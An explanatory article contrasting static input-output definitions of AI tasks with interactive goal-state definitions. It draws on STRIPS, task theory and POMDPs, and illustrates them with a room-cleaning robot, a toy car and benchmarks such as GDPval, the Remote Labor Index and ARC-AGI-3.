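# Two ways to define an AI task: a mapping from input to output, or an interactive process with a goal state

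## What AI tests measure, and two example tasks

An AI test gives a system a task and scores the result. Designers define the task in one of two ways. In a static test, they fix every input in advance, and the system must return an acceptable output for each, such as the name of the animal in a picture or the answer to an exam question. In an interactive test, they place the system in a situation where its actions affect what it encounters next. The system succeeds if the situation ends in a state the designers specified, or stays in that state for a specified time.

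An untidy room can be used for either kind of test. A tester can show a model a photograph of the room, with clothes on the floor and cups on the desk, and ask what to do first. "Pick up the clothes" and "take the cups to the kitchen" would both be acceptable, and the test ends with the answer. The tester can also put the model in charge of a robot and ask it to leave the room clean. The model then has to find the laundry basket, which may be in a cupboard that the camera can't see into. If it drops a cup on the way to the kitchen, it also has to deal with broken china that wasn't in the photograph. The tester judges only the final state of the room, so a sensible first step gets no credit by itself.

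The robot version has become more plausible. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic can now do most of the basic tasks in Artificial Analysis' preview test of robotics, which measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world.

Driving can be tested in the same two ways. A tester can show the model a recorded scene, such as a cyclist wobbling on the right while a lorry approaches, and ask for the right manoeuvre. The model's answer does not change the recording. The tester can instead have the model drive the car home. If it brakes a little late, the car ends up closer to the cyclist than it was in the recording, and the model must make its next decision from that position. Driving also has a different kind of goal from cleaning. Cleaning a room is an achievement goal, because the robot can stop once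 the room is clean. Driving without a crash is a maintenance goal, which must be met throughout the trip, so the model fails if it hits the cyclist even if the car later reaches home.

### Models, agents and what surrounds them

A *model* is the trained program itself, now usually a large language model, which takes in text and often pictures and outputs text. It cannot act on its surroundings by itself. An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal and observes the results. A layer of ordinary software called the *harness* turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and instructions and carrying out the actions it outputs. For the cleaning robot, the harness would pass camera images to the model and translate "open the cupboard" into motor commands. It would also set how much of the past hour the model can look back on, which matters a great deal. A *benchmark*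 is a published collection of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different people can compare systems by the same standard.

*A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (Hartmann and Koller, 2024) defines the remaining terms in ways that most of the field would recognise. The *environment* is "anything outside the agent". Its *state* is the condition of everything relevant to the task at one moment, such as where each sock lies and whether the cupboard is open. An *action* is something the agent does to change the state or to learn more about it, and an *observation* is the information the agent receives from the environment in return. In chess and small puzzles, the observation shows the whole state, but Hartmann and Koller call this rare in realistic tasks. The robot's camera covers only one side of the room, and a driver can't see behind a parked van, so an agent often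 has to act just to learn more about the state.

Some actions also make the goal permanently unreachable. Hartmann and Koller mention a mining puzzle in which the agent can destroy the gold it is trying to get, and a simulated set of everyday apps in which it can delete the shopping orders it needs. In a static test, by contrast, a wrong answer affects only the score for that question.

A test can be static or interactive whether its output is an answer or an action. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* recognises both as outputs of a task in its section *Tasks*. In EmbodiedQA, one of the benchmarks in Hartmann and Koller's survey, an agent moves through a simulated house to answer questions such as whether there is a bathtub in the bathroom. The output is a word, but the test is interactive because the agent's movements determine what it sees. Mind2Web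 tests the use of websites, but it is static, like the recorded street scene. It provides recordings of people's sessions instead of a working environment, and the scoring compares the system's proposed clicks with the recorded ones step by step.

A *score* is what a system achieved on one occasion, on one set of tasks, with one harness, whereas a *capability* is what the system can do under stated conditions. People want to know about capabilities but have to infer them from scores, and low scores are an especially unreliable guide. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and had people inspect a selection of hard tasks, on which three leading models had succeeded in at most a third of their attempts. They rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In all four tasks that reached the reviewers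 from one benchmark, GAIA2, the checker (the program that decides whether the agent reached the goal) waited for events that the converted simulation never triggered. Every run timed out whatever the agent did, so a zero on those tasks is not evidence about any model's capability.

### Where the two framings come from

Early AI research relied heavily on goals and processes. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that compared the current situation with the desired one and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. Newell and Simon developed this idea into the *problem space*, which consists of a set of possible states, a set of operators that turn one state into another, a starting state and a goal. Solving a problem then means finding a path from the starting state to the goal. Newell worked on the subject for the rest of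 his life. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces this work from his first programs through problem spaces to Soar, his late attempt at a unified theory of cognition.

The planning program STRIPS gave this scheme a form that later researchers could reuse. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) designed it for the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute, where a robot would face problems of "rearranging objects" and "navigating". STRIPS describes the starting situation as a list of logical statements, such as "the robot is at the door" and "box B is at place a". Each operator has a name, a precondition that says when the robot may use it, a list of statements that become true, and a list of statements that stop being true. The goal is also a logical statement, such as "some box is at place b". The program looks for a sequence of operators that leads to a description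 from which it can prove the goal.

An earlier system by Cordell Green needed explicit rules for everything an operator left unchanged, so after each move it might have to prove that the boxes were still where they had been. Nilsson and Fikes avoided this by having each operator list only what it changes and assuming that everything else stays the same. For example, an operator for carrying a sock to the basket doesn't need to specify that the books stay on the shelf.

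STRIPS does all this before the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish an operator, which changes the description inside the program, from the routine that drives the robot's wheels. If the description is complete and correct, the plan works as written. Hartmann and Koller say the same of planning puzzles in use today: an agent that sees the whole state and knows what every action does can reach the goal by search alone, without interaction. An agent in a bedroom is not given such a description. The early planners therefore included the goal and the process in the definition of the problem, but mostly left out the unexpected results of acting.

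Machine learning researchers instead built their field around datasets of labelled examples. They collect a large number of inputs, write the correct output next to each, and hold some of the examples back. They train a program on the rest and report how often it gets the held-back ones right. ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs labelled with the things they show, became the best-known case after its release in 2009, and a contest based on it helped to establish neural networks as the leading method in image recognition. The format was attractive because a laboratory needed no robot, a test took minutes, and groups in different places could compare their results directly. Researchers later used the same format to test language models, with exam questions in mathematics, law, medicine and similar subjects. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards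 for its actions, continued to use environments, mostly games and simulated robots.

Language-model agents then made goals and environments central to testing again. Some early agent tasks were adapted from existing tests. HotpotQA, for example, was a set of questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles. Hartmann and Koller describe how researchers turned it into an agent task by adding three actions: searching for an article, looking up a phrase in it and submitting the answer. Other groups built environments from the start, such as OSWorld, in which the agent operates a desktop computer. Shi and colleagues put the number of agent benchmarks that have appeared since 2024 at more than 200. Their common format defines a task by an instruction, an environment, a set of tests and a sample solution. This resembles STRIPS, with the environment in place of the initial description and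 the tests in place of the goal statement. Unlike STRIPS, the format doesn't list operators and their effects, so the agent may try anything its tools permit and learns the effects by acting.

The ARC-AGI series of tests has changed how it frames a task. The first two versions were sets of visual puzzles devised by the researcher François Chollet, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes them as measuring "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to discover the rules and even the aim.

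### One model, several scores

As of late 2026, the leading models score near the maximum on many older tests. Of the 54 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues ran, 13 are largely saturated, with the best models scoring above 90%. These include GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that was hard when it was released. The same models also work as agents for long periods without help. A single model can therefore have very different kinds of scores, and a reader who sees only one may badly misjudge the model.

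OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a good example. The figures below come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, both from September 2026. The two ARC-AGI-3 rows are for the model's highest reasoning-effort setting.

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve very hard mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Finish jobs on a computer, at roughly 40 minutes each | 72.6% |
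| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Work out and win unfamiliar games, with its own notes as memory | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's harness | Work out and win the same games, with its earlier reasoning kept | 98.6% |

The last two rows describe the same model playing the same games under different harnesses. Under the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The harness adapted to OpenAI's system preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. These changes closed nearly the whole gap and cut the cost of the run from about $26,000 to $17,000. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none".

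OpenAI had already seen this effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly on these games even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of its poor performance to the harness. Much of the press then overlooked the harness's role. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% (its best result, at a slightly lower effort setting) with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

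GPT-6 Astra can master practically all of these unfamiliar games when it has access to its earlier reasoning, but it does a good deal worse when it has to rely on its own notes. Any claim about its capability needs to state which condition applies, so ARC Prize has decided to publish both scores. The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface, while the provider's harness shows what a model can do with the features its makers built for it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the gap remains for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 100% on the provider's harness and 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%.

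A gap of this size is probably unusual. Across their 54 benchmarks, Shi and colleagues found that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness. ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on remembering what one has tried, and its two harnesses differ in how they handle memory.

Interactive tests sometimes yield the higher score. In figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' own documents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scores 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent repairs faults in real software, and 59.0% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

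## A task as a mapping from inputs to outputs

In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) examines what language researchers are doing when they publish a dataset as a challenge and compete for the best score on it. He defines a language task as a mapping from an input space (everything the system could receive) to an output or action space (everything it could return or do), where at least one of the two contains natural language. The mapping has to conform to a task description, such as "translate this into French" or "say whether the sentence is true of the picture".

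The description of the task, which Schlangen calls *intensional*, is usually informal. It uses words like "translation" without defining them, so people must rely on what they already know about translating. Researchers usually also describe the task *extensionally*, with a dataset of example inputs paired with correct outputs. A dataset for French translation might contain 2,000 English sentences, but the task covers every possible English sentence.

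A dataset can therefore be accurate and still represent its task badly. Schlangen imagines a set of correctly captioned giraffe pictures, which would be a fair sample of giraffe description but a poor sample of picture description. A dataset can also let a system succeed without doing the task. The first large set of questions about pictures was released in 2015, and researchers soon found that models could perform competitively on it without seeing the pictures, because they could often guess the answers from the language alone. Another group then built a less biased dataset for the same task.

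Researchers mostly care about a task because they think doing it well requires certain capabilities, such as working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. They treat a high score as evidence that a system has those capabilities. Schlangen is wary of this argument. It is trivially true if the capability is just the ability to do the task, but it may be wrong if the capability is more specific, because a model can exploit statistical patterns that people would never pick up. He also found little research on whether success at one task implies success at another, which someone would need to know before concluding from a model's exam results that it could clean a room.

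Later work on evaluation adopted the definition. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) cite it and observe that machine learning researchers tend to let the dataset define the task. They also define a metric as a count of successes and failures among individual outputs, summarised in one number. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) also describe a task as a mapping to an output or action space. They aimed to record existing usage and avoid new terms, so their choice is some evidence that the definition has become standard.

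Carro and colleagues list the number of steps and the number of exchanges with a user as further attributes of a task, so their definition also covers conversations and agents. With enough ingenuity, one can even treat an agent's whole policy as a single large mapping. Most static tests use the idea much more narrowly, which is easiest to see in their scoring.

### The score and its assumptions

Call the system *f*, an input *x*, and the system's output *f*(*x*). For each input, the tester has a set *Y*(*x*) of accepted answers, which often contains just one answer *y*. With *n* test items, the score is

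score(*f*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [ *f*(*x*) ∈ *Y*(*x*) ]

The square bracket equals 1 if the output is among the accepted answers and 0 if it isn't. The sign Σ adds these values over all *n* items, so the score is the fraction the system got right. The tester treats the items as draws from a fixed distribution, a pool of possible questions in which each has a set chance of selection. The score then estimates how often the system would be right across the whole pool.

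The estimate can be rough. The GPQA-Diamond science test has 198 questions. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 94.6%, a difference of about three questions. A different set of 198 questions from the same pool could easily reverse the order.

Suppose a tester wants to turn "clean this room" into an item for such a test. A photograph wouldn't show the laundry basket, so the tester adds a note saying that the basket is in the left-hand cupboard, cups go in the dishwasher and books go on the shelf. The question asks for a full list of steps, and the answer key accepts any list that puts every object in its place. This is a reasonable test item, but answering it is a much smaller job than cleaning the room, because the scoring formula depends on four assumptions, each of which removes some of the work.

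The system receives only *x*, so *x* must contain all the information needed. The note about the cupboard supplies information that the system would otherwise have to search for, after first realising that a basket was worth looking for. A tester could accept "Where is the basket?" as a correct answer, but the test item would end before anyone replied.

The formula also assumes that an answer has no effect on later inputs. The tester presents the same next item whatever the model answers, and nothing happens within an item after the answer, so repairing mistakes is not part of the task. If the fourth step on the model's list would in practice knock a cup off the desk, the fifth step can still send the cup to the dishwasher, and the list still matches the answer key.

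Correctness also has to be visible in the output alone. The person marking the list compares it with the key and never looks at a floor. A cleaner spends part of the job checking, for instance by looking under the bed or noticing that a stain is still there after the first wipe. The model doesn't have to check, because "wipe the desk" counts as a correct step even if the stain needs three attempts.

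Finally, the formula has no term for time or cost. A model that answers correctly in a second and one that takes an hour both score 1. This matters for the room because cleaning, unlike a written answer, has no built-in end, so a cleaner has to judge when more tidying isn't worth the time. A robot that keeps vacuuming the same rug for hours has failed to do that. Testers can publish the cost next to the score, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra, but the reader then has to weigh one against the other.

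### Where the framing works well

These assumptions also make static tests cheap to run and easy to repeat on another system. Raji and colleagues trace this style of testing to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA and IBM promoted what became known as the Common Task Framework. It combined a public set of labelled training data, a group of competitors and a neutral referee who scored their programs. Researchers who had been getting new results about twice a year could now evaluate an experiment every hour.

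Before a US government programme began building a shared database of face images in 1993, only a few research groups had reported results on common images, so nobody could make an informed comparison between face recognition algorithms.

A failure in a static test is also easy to locate. The tester can see which item the system got wrong and repeat it, changing one thing at a time. Researchers who removed the pictures from questions about pictures found that some models still scored well, so those models could answer without seeing them. In a two-hour cleaning job, the cause of a failure might be any of several hundred actions, and a second attempt would go differently.

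Some real work fits the four assumptions closely. A precisely stated theorem contains what a prover needs to know about the goal, and other mathematicians can judge the proof without asking how long it took or how many attempts came before it. OpenAI published two new results on the gaps between prime numbers alongside GPT-6 Astra, and readers can assess them this way. Translating a sentence fits nearly as well. Schlangen counts translation among his "product tasks", which have direct value to the people who use them. But the first assumption can fail even here, because a translator putting "you" into German needs to know whether the speakers are friends, and a single sentence may not include that information.

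Raji and colleagues accept tests of this kind, but object when researchers use a framework designed for narrow, practical tasks to claim general progress in "language understanding" or "visual understanding". In their view, the designers of tests of these general abilities often assemble whatever tasks are easily available, without a theory of the ability they want to measure.

### Finished work delivered in one go

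Proofs and translations clearly fit the definition. A less obvious case is a job that takes a professional hours or days, but where the client describes the work in one message and receives one finished product. Two well-known tests consist entirely of such jobs.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, collected for OpenAI. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. In one task, which Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces, a sound technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band from a written description of five musicians and their equipment. For a public subset of 220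 tasks, experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) tests AI models on 240 freelance projects, most of them from the online marketplace Upwork. The model receives the brief and the input files and has to produce, for example, an animated advertisement or a 3D model of a ring. The projects took the original freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5. Human judges decide whether the model's version is at least as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share that passes is called the automation rate.

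Both tests fit the formula. The input *x* is the brief with its files, the output *f*(*x*) is the deliverable, and *Y*(*x*) is the set of deliverables the judges would accept. Nobody can write that set down in advance, so people have to judge each deliverable. This makes static testing much more expensive, since a single GDPval comparison takes an expert more than an hour.

A mapping accurately describes what the judges score, but it poorly describes how the model produces the output, because the model works as an agent. It opens files, searches the web, writes drafts and looks at them. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 24 turns per GDPval task for GPT-6 Astra, 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. The computer responds to what the model does but the client never does, which is why Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe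 both tests as "one-shot".

### Two very different scores for GPT-5.5

Claude Opus 4.1 led GDPval at its launch in autumn 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis runs the tasks on newer models, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads its late-2026 ranking with 1866 points, just ahead of Muse Wonder Full and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Those points come from comparing models with each other, so they don't show how often the current leaders match a human professional.

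Scores on the Remote Labor Index started much lower, with the best agent at launch, Manus, completing 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which the newsletter Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026, reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the testers also gave the newer models more professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. In the original runs, the computer-use agents had a default limit of one hour, and an average deliverable cost $2.34 to produce.

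GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests supply the full brief at the start and accept one delivery at the end, so the framing can't explain a gap that large. The kind of work probably explains most of it. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index has a lot of video, audio and 3D design. Mazeika and colleagues left content writing out of the index because AI could already do many of those projects. Brand and Burnham also point out that the freelance projects take people longer. That looks like a weaker explanation, since the Center for AI Safety found that within the index a model's success rate does not fall as human completion time rises.

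### Missing context and revision

Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the complete brief helps. They shortened the GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context, so some of its score on the full prompts depended on work the prompt writer had already done. The experiment covers only this one older model, which could not ask anyone for the missing details, so it shows how much losing context hurts performance more than how well a model can recover that context.

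A human professional would often ask questions. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as asking targeted questions when the answer could change the result, but a one-shot test gives no credit for asking. The standard prompt for the Remote Labor Index includes the instruction "Do not ask any questions." OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) acknowledges the same limit in GDPval. A lawyer may need to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help, and may have to revise the brief once the client has read it, but GDPval covers only the work in between.

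Models can still improve their work by revising it before delivery. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them. The share of runs in which it looked at its own work rose from 15% to 97%, serious formatting errors in its PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues likewise attribute many failures on the freelance projects to agents that couldn't check their work and fix the mistakes. The Center for AI Safety now adds a second agent that criticises each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises until the critic is satisfied or the money runs out. The Center says this improves results. But the critic can judge the work only against the brief, so it can't point out, as a real client might, that the brief was wrong.

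The need for self-contained tasks also limited which jobs the Remote Labor Index included. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires a team or contact with the client, such as tutoring. They also excluded search engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear and nobody can judge them from the deliverable. These and their other criteria reduced Upwork's 64 categories to 43, and the finished test covers 23. They acknowledge that an agent could complete every project and still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out. Brand and Burnham expect that if AI scored very high on these tests, people would delegate more tasks and spend more of their time planning and checking, but would not hand over whole jobs.

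Checking and redoing a model's work can use up most or all of the time it saves. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 produced a deliverable 90 times faster than an expert. But when they added the time an expert needs to review the result (109 minutes on average) and to do the job from scratch whenever the result isn't good enough, the process was only 1.12 times faster than an expert working alone. The older GPT-4o was 327 times faster before these additions and 0.87 times as fast after them, so an expert who tried it first would on average have finished later than one working alone.

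## A task as a starting state, a goal and a process in between

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score only what a model delivers. A definition that also covers the work leading to it has to include the situation the system starts in, what it can do there, and how the situation changes. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) proposed such a definition, using engineering as its example. An aircraft designer can change the wind speed in a simulation and knows what the change means physically, but AI researchers had no common scale for comparing a board game with a question-answering test. The proposed definition describes the task and its surroundings but not the system's "mind", so that the same description can be used for any system.

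### The world, the problem and the task

The definition starts with a *world*, which has five parts:

W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩

V is the set of variables, meaning everything that can change or hold a value, such as the position of each sock in the untidy room. F is the dynamics, the rules that turn one state into the next: S(t+δ) = F(S(t)), where δ is a short time step. S₀ is the initial state. D lists the values each variable can take, and R lists relations that hold in every state, for example that no sock is in two places at once.

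A complete state gives every variable a value, while a *partial state* gives values to only some, so it covers many complete states. "The room is clean" is a partial state because it specifies where the socks and cups are but not whether the window is open.

An agent consists of a controller, which is the AI system, and a body. In the theory, the body is just a list of the variables the controller can read and a list of those it can change. A *problem* consists of an initial state, goal states to reach and failure states to avoid. A *solution* is a sequence of actions that passes through all of the goal states and none of the failure states.

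A *task* is a problem assigned to an agent, and the assignment includes how the agent learns what to do. The agent may get a full description at the start, or only a reward when it reaches certain states. Cleaning a room is therefore a different task for a robot told "clean the room" than for one that has to infer its owner's wishes from occasional praise.

### A small driving task

Thórisson and colleagues illustrate the definition with a simplified car. It has a mass of 2 and stands still at position 2 on a frictionless surface, with 10 units of energy in the tank. The agent controls only the engine's power, which it can set anywhere from 0 to 10. The goal is

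g = {position > 10, time < 5, energy > 0}

The car must get past position 10 in under five seconds with some energy left. Time and energy are state variables, like position, because Thórisson and colleagues hold that every realistic task has limits on both.

A little physics shows which ways of driving succeed. The engine's work turns into energy of motion, so after *t* seconds at constant power *P* the speed *v* satisfies ½ × 2 × *v*² = *P* × *t*, which gives *v* = √(*Pt*). Adding up the speed over time gives a distance of ⅔ × √*P* × *t*^(3/2). The car has to cover 8 units, so the trip takes

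*t* = 12^(2/3) / *P*^(1/3) ≈ 5.24 / ∛*P*

The car arrives in under five seconds if *P* is above about 1.15. It uses *P* × *t* units of energy, which stays below 10 if *P* is under about 2.64. The car reaches the goal at any constant power between those two values. In the table below, the first and third rows are examples from Thórisson and colleagues, and the other two follow from the same equations.

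| How the agent drives | Arrival | Energy left | Goal reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power 0.15 all the way | 9.865 s | 8.52 | No, too late |
| Power 2 all the way | 4.16 s | 1.68 | Yes |
| Power 10 until the tank is empty, after 1 s | 2.863 s | 0 | No, no energy left |
| Power 10 for 0.9 s, then coasting | 2.97 s | 1 | Yes |

The fastest trip fails because it empties the tank. An agent that releases the pedal a tenth of a second earlier arrives slightly later and succeeds. It could also accelerate gently at first and harder later, or alternate between the two, so there are unlimited correct paths.

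So there is no single reference answer. If a tester recorded a drive at power 2 and marked other drives by how closely they matched it, the short burst would score badly even though it gets the car there sooner. Hartmann and Koller make the same criticism of tests that compare an agent's actions with a recorded sequence, since most tasks can be solved in several ways.

A static test can also accept several answers, but a marker can usually judge each one by reading it. A list of pedal positions alone isn't enough to tell whether the car will arrive, because that also depends on the car's mass, the surface and the fuel. On a rough road, for example, driving at power 2 might get the car there too late. The tester therefore has to calculate what happens or watch it happen.

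Thórisson and colleagues suggest measuring a task's difficulty by the share of possible action sequences that solve it, which is the chance that an agent acting at random would succeed. If the agent in the driving task picked one constant power at random, it would succeed about 15% of the time. Two such trips in a row, each with a full tank, would both succeed only about 2% of the time, because the chances multiply. Counting all the sequences is practical only for very small tasks, though, and Thórisson and colleagues say a full theory does not exist yet. *Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* (Belenchia, 2021), a master's thesis co-supervised by Thórisson, continued the work by basing tasks on models of cause and effect.

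The goal also doesn't require the car to stop, though most passengers would want it to. In the drive at power 2, the car passes position 10 at nearly 3 units per second and keeps going. Thórisson and colleagues mention requiring the speed to become 0 as one possible extension. Since nothing in this world can slow the car down, the designer would also have to add friction or a brake.

### The version used for language-model agents

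The toy car's body lets the agent read only the car's position. It has no speedometer, clock or fuel gauge, so the agent must track its remaining energy by remembering how it has used the pedal. The standard mathematical model for such situations in research on agents is the *partially observable Markov decision process*. Hartmann and Koller use a version with five parts, ⟨S, A, T, O, Ω⟩, and add an initial state and a goal.

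| Symbol | Meaning | In the untidy room |
|---|---|---|
| S | All possible states | Every arrangement of socks, cups and furniture |
| A | All actions | Moving, looking, grasping, opening, stopping |
| T: S × A → S | The transition function, which gives the next state for each state and action | Opening a closed cupboard leads to a state with an open cupboard |
| O | All possible observations | Camera images |
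| Ω: S × A → O | The observation function, which gives what the agent observes | Opening the cupboard produces an image of its contents |
| S₀ | The initial state | Clothes on the floor, cups on the desk, basket in the cupboard |
| G | The goal specification | "Leave the room clean" |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the room got there. Many textbook versions give the probabilities of several possible next states and use a numerical reward in place of a goal. Hartmann and Koller leave out tasks that have only a reward because they are interested in agents that receive an explicit goal.

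The goal G is a sentence, and scoring the task requires a corresponding set of goal states, S_G. The agent succeeds if the current state is in S_G. If the goal is to answer a question, G corresponds instead to a set of correct actions, usually submitting a particular answer. Some instructions don't describe the goal state directly. In one of Hartmann and Koller's examples, a user asks for a playlist with enough songs for today's workout, so the agent has to find out how long the workout is.

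The agent usually also has to decide when it has finished and then take a "stop" action. Some environments instead end the run as soon as the agent reaches a goal state. This makes the task easier, because a robot could then succeed by moving things around until the room happened to count as clean, without recognising that it was.

The two definitions largely agree, but they treat time differently. In Hartmann and Koller's formula, the state changes when the agent acts. They also describe environments that change by themselves, such as one where a bird hatches from an egg, but as an addition to the basic scheme. In the task theory, the dynamics run continuously, so the car keeps rolling while the agent decides what to do. A one-second pause makes little difference to a messy bedroom, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that time.

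The definitions also differ in whether success depends on the process or only on the result. A test that checks only the final state would pass a robot that smashed a vase and swept up the pieces. Under Thórisson and colleagues' definition, a broken vase can be a failure state, and reaching a failure state even once rules out success. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues compare the choice to judging a tennis player by the final score or by watching the match. The final score is much easier to use, but it leaves out a lot about how the player got there.

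### Reaching a goal and keeping it

A clean room is an achievement goal, and driving without a crash is a maintenance goal. Thórisson and colleagues argue that these are one kind of goal, because even an achievement has to last long enough for someone to detect it. If the robot puts the last sock in the basket and immediately knocks the basket over, the room was clean for an instant, but nobody would accept that as success. In their view, the agent has to hold an achievement goal only briefly compared with the length of the task, and a maintenance goal for longer. Some goals fall in between, such as keeping the room tidy from five until six while visitors are there.

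Suppose a task lasts *L* minutes and the goal has to hold for *d* minutes. On their account, the agent succeeds if the goal holds from *t* to *t* + *d* for some starting time *t* between 0 and *L* − *d*. If a room has to stay clean for one minute during an hour of cleaning, that minute can begin at any time in the first 59. If the goal is to drive for an hour without a crash, *d* equals *L*, so *t* can only be 0 and the goal has to hold for the whole hour.

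So the argument works, but the size of *L* − *d* matters a lot in practice, because it is the time available for making and correcting mistakes. The cleaning robot can knock over a pile of books and restack them, but the car has no such time, and a single crash means failure. An agent that makes frequent mistakes but corrects them well could be very good at cleaning and very bad at driving, even though both goals have the same form.

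"Safe" is harder to define than "clean". Someone can confirm that a room is clean by looking at it when the robot has finished. The safety of a drive depends on the whole path, so an undamaged car outside the house doesn't show that the drive was safe. The car may have forced a cyclist off the road ten minutes earlier.

Designers can still express it in terms of states. They can list every collision as a failure state and require the path to avoid them all, or they can add a variable that counts collisions and require it to be 0 at the end. The toy car already has a similar variable, the energy left in the tank, which partly records how the agent drove. Both methods work only if the designers thought of the right things to record. For example, a collision counter would miss a cyclist who swerved into a ditch without touching the car.

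People also mean more by "safe" than that nothing went wrong on one trip. Suppose a driver passes a parked van at 50 km/h and couldn't stop if a child stepped out from behind it. If no child steps out, the path contains no failure state, but the driving was still dangerous. In this sense, safety is a property of the driver's policy, the rule that determines what the driver would do in each situation, and one successful drive is weak evidence that the policy is safe. A tester can add failure states such as "too fast near a blocked view", or run the same policy through many variations of the scene, as tests of real driving systems do.

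### Degrees of interaction

The formal definitions apply equally to a robot in a bedroom and an agent that edits a file, but the environments behave very differently. The easiest case is a sandbox, where an agent repairing a copy of a program can undo its edits and start again, so a mistake only wastes time. A robot in a bedroom can easily move a misplaced sock, but it can't undo breaking a cup. In traffic, the world also changes while the agent does nothing. People complicate things further because they have their own plans and react to what the agent does.

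Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) turned such differences into a score in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They worked with METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents mainly on software tasks, and had noticed that agents struggled in environments that seemed "messier". They listed 16 factors and gave a task one point for each factor present. The roboticist Juyang Weng had earlier proposed "task muddiness", a similar scheme that rates a task along several axes.

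Several of METR's factors concern how the environment behaves. A task gets a point if the agent can't easily return to the starting state, if the environment changes in important ways on its own, if an opponent exploits the agent's weaknesses, or if the agent has to coordinate with others in real time. It also gets a point if mistakes can be irreversible. Raters judged this by whether a fairly weak human worker in the field would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the job.

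Another factor is how hard it is for the agent to tell what its actions caused. Kwa and colleagues describe an agent trying to speed up a computer network that sometimes fails for unrelated reasons. When a failure follows one of the agent's changes, the agent can't easily tell whether the change caused it. This problem hardly arises in a sandbox where nothing happens unless the agent acts. Other factors are scarce resources, unclear scoring, the lack of any way to check an answer, and the need to seek out information.

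METR's own tasks were fairly tidy. They averaged 3.2 out of 16 points for messiness, and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point was associated with a success rate roughly 8.1% lower than expected from the task's length. However, progress was about equally fast on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half.

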